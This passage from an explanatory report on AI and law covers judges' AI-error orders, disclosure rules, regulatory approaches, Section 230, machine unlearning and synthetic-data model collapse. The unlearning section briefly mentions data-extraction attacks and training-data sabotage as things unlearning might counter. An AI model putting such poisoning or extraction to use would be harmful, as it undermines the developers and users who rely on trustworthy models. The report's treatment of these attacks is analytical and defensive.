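
This argument is plausible but so far has little evidence behind it. The survey recorded similar fears, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured anyone's skill. One respondent thought legal AI had the same potential as the databases that replaced research in printed books. A proper test would randomly assign law students to write with or without AI for a term, then have them all analyze a new problem unaided.

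### Two judges' orders with AI errors

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal district court in southern Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people unconnected to the lawsuit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

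The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order three days later. He removed the original from public view and, in an August 1 order, called the mistakes "clerical." In October Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked him about AI. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with the draft, which had gone onto the docket without the usual review. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case.

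Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey also withdrew an inaccurate opinion. In a letter quoted in ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, he wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure," and against chambers policy. Neals now has a written policy that bans generative AI in research and drafting.

On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction against the same Mississippi law and ordered the case reassigned, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

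### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

According to Butler, who moderated the webinar for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Cyphert and Braswell both rejected mandatory disclosure rules as counterproductive. Butler does not specify whether they meant rules for judges or for the people who file documents. They probably meant judges, since Braswell's alternative was for judges to explain their use of AI voluntarily.

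Braswell objected that such rules create "a chilling effect" when people need to use the technology to learn about it. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, another account of the webinar, describes a related risk of "shadow use," in which people keep using AI but hide it.

Butler quotes Cyphert on the need to understand AI: "You can't assess risks and benefits if you don't understand the technology." Cyphert encouraged judges to attend webinars, read research and talk to their peers. This is a good argument for training, but it counts against disclosure only if Braswell is right that a rule would discourage judges from learning. It also doesn't rule out softer measures, and WVU Today reported that the research pointed to a need for clearer disclosure policies.

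Cyphert told WVU Today that AI tools are "increasingly embedded in everyday software." She did not present this as an objection to disclosure, but it suggests a stronger one, because it makes it hard to say what a judge would have to disclose. In the federal survey, fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools and then, two questions later, said they did not use AI in their work. Wingate's ordinary citation checker also contains AI. The federal courts' own attempts to write AI rules are close to being shelved, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

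However, a losing party can challenge only the errors they can see. Braswell herself gave the example of a judge who asks AI for a legal framework in an employment discrimination case. The model may favor the defense because large firms publish more articles from that side. Unless the worker knew that the judge had used AI, they would have no reason to ask for another look at the framework.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley made a broader argument based on accountability. He said that the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software," and called for formal measures to prevent misuse of AI. He also asked both judges to restore their original orders to the docket. Wingate refused because he did not want anyone, including self-represented litigants, to cite a flawed draft.

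The two orders only partly support a disclosure rule, which would probably not have prevented the errors. Neals's intern did not disclose the use of ChatGPT even inside chambers, so Neals could not have disclosed it. Lawyers found the mistakes without being told that AI was involved, and Wingate blamed a failure of human review. But with a rule, the parties in Mississippi could have learned in July that the "clerical" errors came from a draft written with AI, instead of having to wait for a senator's letter.

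That suggests a narrower duty, under which judges who withdraw or correct an order because of AI errors could be required to say so and to keep the original available, clearly marked as withdrawn. This would do little to discourage experimenting, and courts would not have to decide whether every spelling checker counts as AI. But it would not reveal hidden bias, so Braswell's employment example still supports a broader duty.

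National guidance does not currently require federal judges to disclose their use of AI. Interim guidance from July 2025 recommends that they consider whether to disclose it, and to whom, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The guidance also tells them to verify all AI output and warns against delegating core judicial functions. The courts declined to publish the guidance, Bloomberg Government reported, so outsiders have to rely on the letter's summary.

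Courts have been more willing to impose rules on the people who appear before them, but they disagree about whether to require disclosure. The superior court in Cherokee County, Georgia, requires a disclaimer on filings prepared with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). The law review article *Mandatory AI Disclosures* argues for a single nationwide standard that builds on lawyers' existing duties of honesty to courts. New York's courts require lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, but not to disclose AI use, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Connecticut's courts also require verification, from both lawyers and people representing themselves, and threaten sanctions that can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.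 At the Caribbean Court of Justice, filers should disclose AI use if the court asks, and explain how they checked the output, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*.

For filings, verification addresses the harm more directly than disclosure does, because a false citation misleads a court with or without a disclaimer. The argument for disclosure is stronger for judges, because a judge can order a lawyer to explain a suspicious brief, but a party has no comparable power over a judge.

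Better data could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could compare similar courts before and after some of them adopted disclosure rules, checking a random sample of filings and orders for false citations and quotations because some errors go unreported. Anonymous surveys in the same courts could test Braswell's prediction. A drop in reported use after a rule took effect would be evidence of a chilling effect. If use held steady but few people disclosed it, that would mean people were hiding it.

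The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that it collects data on attorney sanctions only in bankruptcy cases and does not systematically track court action over AI filings. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that Congress require courts to report AI-related sanctions in aggregate. Those reports would help show whether disclosure orders deter lawyers, but they would omit judges' errors, because judges do not sanction themselves.

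## Regulating AI, and the limits of removing data from a model

Ethics rules and court orders govern the lawyers and judges who use AI, but not the companies that build it. Cyphert wrote about regulating those companies in *Confronting the Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published in volume 20 of the *FIU Law Review*. Polls show that Americans favor regulating AI, and many technology companies say they would welcome it. She sought to explain why the United States still had no comprehensive federal rules and why she thought it should.

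### Six obstacles and three substitutes

Cyphert gives six reasons why federal regulation of AI is hard. AI is a global issue, and it involves many separate issues. It is developing at a speed she calls unprecedented, and most lawmakers lack the technical expertise to regulate it well. The stakes of getting the rules wrong are so high that they paralyze lawmakers. Federal regulation also faces high-profile hostility.

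Congress could make up for its lack of expertise by letting an agency write the detailed rules, as it does for medicines. An agency can also usually revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. Hostility to regulation depends partly on who holds office. A US law could not govern AI everywhere, but it would bind the American companies that build many of the leading models. Fear of making a mistake is a poor reason to wait, because leaving AI unregulated could also be a serious mistake.

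Cyphert argues that without a federal law, three substitutes will regulate AI: companies' own policies, existing law (mainly antitrust, copyright and privacy) and private lawsuits for harm. She finds important limits in each. A company can weaken its own policy when a competitor gets ahead. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds hold organizations accountable by giving them meaningful incentives. Existing law is enforceable but covers only some harms. Copyright may help a novelist whose book a company copied, but not a prisoner with an unfair risk score. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and the injured person must prove what caused it, often without access to the software.

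She argues that lawmakers should act now because the public supports regulation, they can learn from existing rules, and technology companies "at least claim to welcome it." The last point is weak, as she concedes by writing "at least claim," because a company can support regulation in general and oppose every specific bill. Public support is also limited as a guide, since people who want AI regulated may disagree about how. The lessons from existing rules are more useful because they can help lawmakers choose between proposals.

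### The argument for using the law we have

In 1996 Judge Frank Easterbrook argued against creating a special law of cyberspace. As *Unsettled Law* (2024) recounts, he expected many predictions about new technologies to be wrong, so any effort to fit the law to those predictions would be wasted. The law on older technologies was still unsettled too. He wanted lawmakers to clarify general rules and then apply them to cyberspace as they would to cars, houses or horses.

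Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, has more recently argued for using existing law, specifically product liability, under which companies pay for harm caused by defective products. She thinks critics who say AI is more disruptive than any earlier technology underestimate existing liability law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*. Courts can apply that law while regulators are still working out new rules, which gives companies a reason to be careful.

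This answers Cyphert's point about speed better than a new statute would. However, Sharkey does not propose relying on lawsuits alone. Her model in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) is medical products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which are subject to both federal regulation and product liability, and she describes a feedback loop between the two. Most AI products have no equivalent of the FDA, so her argument supports using existing law now but does not show that existing law is enough.

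The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in mid-2026. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Cyphert calls "short-lived." Trump later issued "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," an order that the University of Miami Law Review's *Mind the Gap* describes as a renewed effort to coordinate AI policy at the federal level. The order has added to uncertainty about preemption, the doctrine under which federal law overrides state law.

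States have filled some of the gaps. FSU College of Law's *Florida's Legal Frontier* lists Florida measures on criminal law, consumer protection, elections and government transparency. These measures support Cyphert's prediction that AI would not go unregulated. However, she expected the country to fall back on existing laws and lawsuits, and new state statutes can do more than those.

### Earlier work on social media and blockchain

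In *A Change is Gonna Come* (2022), Cyphert and Martin had already examined Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it before social media existed. Facebook's algorithms also recommend posts and groups, and Cyphert and Martin asked how an injured person could sue over those recommendations if Section 230 no longer protected Facebook.

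Cyphert and Martin began with Lara Putnam, a professor who reported Facebook groups that appeared to target children for sexual exploitation. Facebook often replied that the groups met its standards, and its recommendation system suggested similar groups to her. Claims over sex trafficking already fall outside Section 230, so Cyphert and Martin used them as an early model for other lawsuits.

They proposed using agency law, which decides when one party is responsible for what another does on its behalf. A company can be directly liable for its own failures, such as poor supervision, or vicariously liable for the acts of its agent. Cyphert had treated GPT-3 similarly a year earlier, when she compared it to a paralegal whose work a lawyer must check. They called agency law a "useful stopgap" and warned that causation would still be difficult to prove, because a victim would have to connect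 the recommendation, and not just the original post, to the injury.

Cyphert (2022), in *Algorithmic Liability*, presented this work to the West Virginia State Bar while the article was awaiting publication. She and Martin thought it highly likely that social media companies would lose the Section 230 shield in some way. That has not happened. The Supreme Court avoided the Section 230 question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day, it held that liability for aiding and abetting generally requires "some special steps" to help the wrongdoer, as Reason (2025) reports. That makes claims against platforms for aiding terrorism, one group the article covers, harder to win even without Section 230.

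Free speech is another obstacle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* warns that some laws against amplification would be "flatly unconstitutional" in the United States. Agency law does not solve this problem, because a court that makes a platform pay for recommending lawful speech is still penalizing speech.

In 2023 Cyphert and Sam Perl published "Blockchain Safe Harbor?", which applies lessons from early internet regulation to blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. As Section 230 shows, lawmakers need to be careful in granting such protection, because it is meant to help a young industry but can remain long after the industry has grown and changed.

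### Removing data and suppressing output

Copyright and privacy law can require a company to delete data, but deletion is much harder once a model has learned from the data. Cyphert and 36 co-authors argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) that policymakers expect too much of machine unlearning, the methods meant to solve this problem. The group posted a preprint in December 2024, and a version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. The group includes computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers from universities, civil society and companies such as Google and Microsoft.

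Interest in unlearning grew out of the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often assume that this right also covers models trained on the data, although lawyers still dispute this. Destroying a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, since the model also reflects data about thousands of other people. Researchers therefore looked for ways to remove only the influence of that person's data.

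With generative AI, "unlearning" came to cover two aims. Removal means eliminating the effect of chosen training data on the model. Suppression means stopping the model, or the product around it, from showing chosen content to users.

A person's record is difficult to remove from a trained model because the model consists of internal numbers, called parameters, and no particular number holds the record. The training dataset works like a database, so a developer can find the record there, delete it, and train a new model from scratch. This guarantees that the deleted record did not affect the new model, and researchers often call it the "gold standard."

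Retraining discards all the earlier training and is often too expensive for today's largest models. A company could handle many deletion requests in one run, but it might still have to retrain repeatedly. Some methods arrange the original training so that a deletion requires redoing only part of it. They keep the guarantee, but a developer can't apply them to a model trained in the ordinary way. Other methods adjust the existing parameters to approximate a retrained model and offer at most a probabilistic guarantee. Researchers developed most of these for systems that sort things into categories, not for generative AI.

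Suppressing content costs less than removing the underlying data from a model. A developer can train the model further to avoid some content, or add a filter that blocks the content before the user sees it. The original data still influences the model, and neither method guarantees that the content will never appear.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. One is that suppressing information in a model's output is not a substitute for removing the data. If a statute requires a company to remove a person's data from its training set, hiding the person's name with a filter would probably not satisfy it.

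Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrains an image model from scratch. The new model may still draw him, because it can combine what it learned from other material, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting comic books, spiders, human figures and the colors red and blue as well might work, but it would remove far more than Spiderman.

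The paper also distinguishes a model from its outputs. A retrained model may contain nothing about a particular patient but still have learned from the records of similar people. If a user types in the patient's address and other details, the model may correctly infer the patient's health. Users can also reintroduce deleted information by including it in a prompt.

Controlling a model's outputs also does not control what people do with them, since a harmless answer can help someone carry out a harmful plan. Finally, unlearning some facts can change a model's answers on subjects that seem unrelated, and a filter can block legitimate material along with its target.

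### Copyright, privacy and safety

US copyright law protects original expression but not ideas or facts. Developers might copy protected works when they build a dataset and train a model, and the output might contain another copy. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on its purpose, its effect on the market and other circumstances. Bogen and colleagues note that courts have accepted intermediate copies in the most comparable earlier cases. They expect courts to be less tolerant of output that is substantially similar to the original, unless it is parody or commentary.

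This makes unlearning an awkward copyright remedy. A filter has no formula for determining when two works are substantially similar, and it cannot distinguish an infringing Spiderman from a lawful parody. It also has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so information about him remains somewhere in the system. Removing data can fail too. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, can still produce something close to Mickey Mouse, partly because people had licensed their own photographs from places such as Disney World.

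The authors also reject retraining as a simple test of whether a company copied an artist's work. A company that retrains a model without the work and still gets a similar picture has not proved that it never copied the artist, because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the data. An artist who gets a different picture from the retrained model has not proved copying either, because training involves chance and two models trained on the same data can produce different results.

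In privacy disputes, removal may be enough if a company used someone's data without consent, but suppression is more relevant if the model reveals private facts. In either case, the company must decide what counts as the person's data. A request to delete someone's photographs might cover only portraits, or also family pictures and photographs with the person in the background. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, which is little time to find the data and retrain a large model.

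Safety is harder still because dangerous knowledge can often be pieced together from harmless information. A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus from a dataset, but a high school chemistry course contains enough information to work out formulas for some toxic molecules. Removing that chemistry would make the model much less useful. The risk also depends partly on what the user already knows and can do, since a formula alone is not a weapon.

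Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool among several and to test it separately for each legal purpose. They recommend that policymakers judge the whole product, including its filters, and ask whether the developer made reasonable efforts instead of demanding perfect results. They say models whose parameters anyone can download need separate attention because the original developer cannot force later users to keep a filter. They also advise lawmakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X."

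A "reasonable efforts" standard risks letting a company keep a profitable model after a weak attempt to fix it, and several authors worked for companies that would benefit. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring independent tests and a record of the methods the company rejected.

### What further research could change

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, acknowledge many of these shortcomings but want researchers to fix them. They use the EU's AI Act as their example and identify six possible uses for unlearning: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing sabotage of the training data, limiting other harmful outputs and complying with copyright law.

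Their formal definition compares unlearning with retraining. Both procedures involve chance, so each could produce a range of models. Let *P* be the probability that retraining produces a model with a certain property, and *Q* the probability that unlearning does. For every such property, the definition requires

*P* ≤ *e*^ε*Q* + δ and *Q* ≤ *e*^ε*P* + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. Larger values allow the probabilities to differ more. Researchers cannot check this directly for large models, so they rely on substitutes such as accuracy tests and attacks that try to detect whether a record was in the training data.

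Even a method that fully met this definition would not solve the Spiderman problem, because it would produce the equivalent of a retrained model, which may still draw the character. Marino and colleagues also limit unlearning to methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes filters. Part of their disagreement with Bogen and colleagues is therefore about what "unlearning" should mean.

Their case is strongest for accuracy. The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, not perfection. A developer might reach that level by removing the effect of some mislabeled medical records without finding them all, although some research suggests that removing only part of the bad data can backfire. Better methods could make this use practical, but more research is less likely to help with Spiderman or toxic chemistry, where the difficulty is deciding what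 to remove without losing much else.

In *Forget Me Not*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) build on the criticism of unlearning but still call unlearning a "vital new tool" and propose a framework that combines it with other privacy protections. Their position is compatible with the advice of Bogen and colleagues, who also see a limited role for unlearning. In practice, regulators have to decide how much proof of forgetting to require before a company can keep its model.

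### Synthetic data in law and medicine

Developers can avoid some copyright and privacy disputes by training on synthetic data, which a model generates. Developers also train on it unintentionally as AI text spreads across the web. Cyphert, Perl and Tu warned in *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (2024) that training on synthetic data could make later models less reliable and eventually hold back the development of the law.

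They relied on two groups of experiments. Researchers at Rice and Stanford trained successive generations of image models on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures. The models degraded quickly when they learned only from synthetic pictures, and also when the researchers kept the same real pictures and added new synthetic ones in each generation. Adding fresh real pictures in every generation delayed the decline much longer. Small amounts of synthetic data even improved performance.

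Other researchers found a similar effect in text and called it model collapse. Each generation of models moved further from the original human writing, and later ones produced text that the first model never would have. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned an existing large language model, giving it further training on a smaller dataset. Nobody had tested the effect by training a new model from scratch each time, because it would have cost too much. Cyphert and colleagues cite an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for a single training run of Google's PaLM model.

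The article describes three harms to law. More hallucinations would expose lawyers to malpractice claims and discipline. Models trained on biased output could amplify the bias. The third harm is stagnation. Lawyers who rely too heavily on models may stop developing new legal theories, and their filings could then become training data that reinforces the same habits. This extends Cyphert's 2021 point about models repeating familiar arguments.

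The legal response they describe came from judges. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Such an order can catch invented cases, whatever their cause, but it doesn't address the quality of training data or ensure that a brief contains any new ideas.

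Newer evidence supports the mechanism more than the forecast. Later research found that collapse is much less likely when developers add synthetic data to their existing human data instead of replacing it. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, even though the web now contains far more AI text. Developers select and check much of their synthetic data, whereas the collapse experiments mostly fed output back into training with little quality control. The threat of stagnation is harder to dismiss because it depends on lawyers' habits as well as the model, and lawyers may rely more on a better model.

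*Code Blue* (Cyphert and Blake, 2025) examines the threat that synthetic data poses to generative medical AI, according to West Virginia University College of Law's *Professor Amy Cyphert Publishes New Scholarship in Houston Journal of Health Law* (2025). Synthetic records can reduce the need to share real patients' files, but if they leave out rare diseases or unusual symptoms, a model trained on them could miss the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

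Real records are an imperfect alternative to synthetic data. In the same journal issue, Morreim (2025), in *Errors in the EMR*, calls mistakes in electronic medical records an under-recognized hazard for AI. Carefully designed synthetic data can also work well for a narrow task. Researchers built synthetic clinical notes from templates based on health records and coding policies, then used them to fine-tune Llama 3-70B, a general language model. Its score for choosing the exact medical billing codes rose from 0.18 to over 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The researchers did not test what happens when models learn from one another's output for several generations.

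Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025) reports that regulators are exploring synthetic data for medical product development and need practical guidance on its use. Unlike most other uses of AI, medicine has a regulator, the FDA, which has moved toward monitoring AI medical products after their release, according to The Regulatory Review's account of Sharkey's work. Product liability gives manufacturers another reason to find errors. For synthetic data, monitoring would need to check results separately for patients with rare conditions, because a good average score could hide a serious failure among them.
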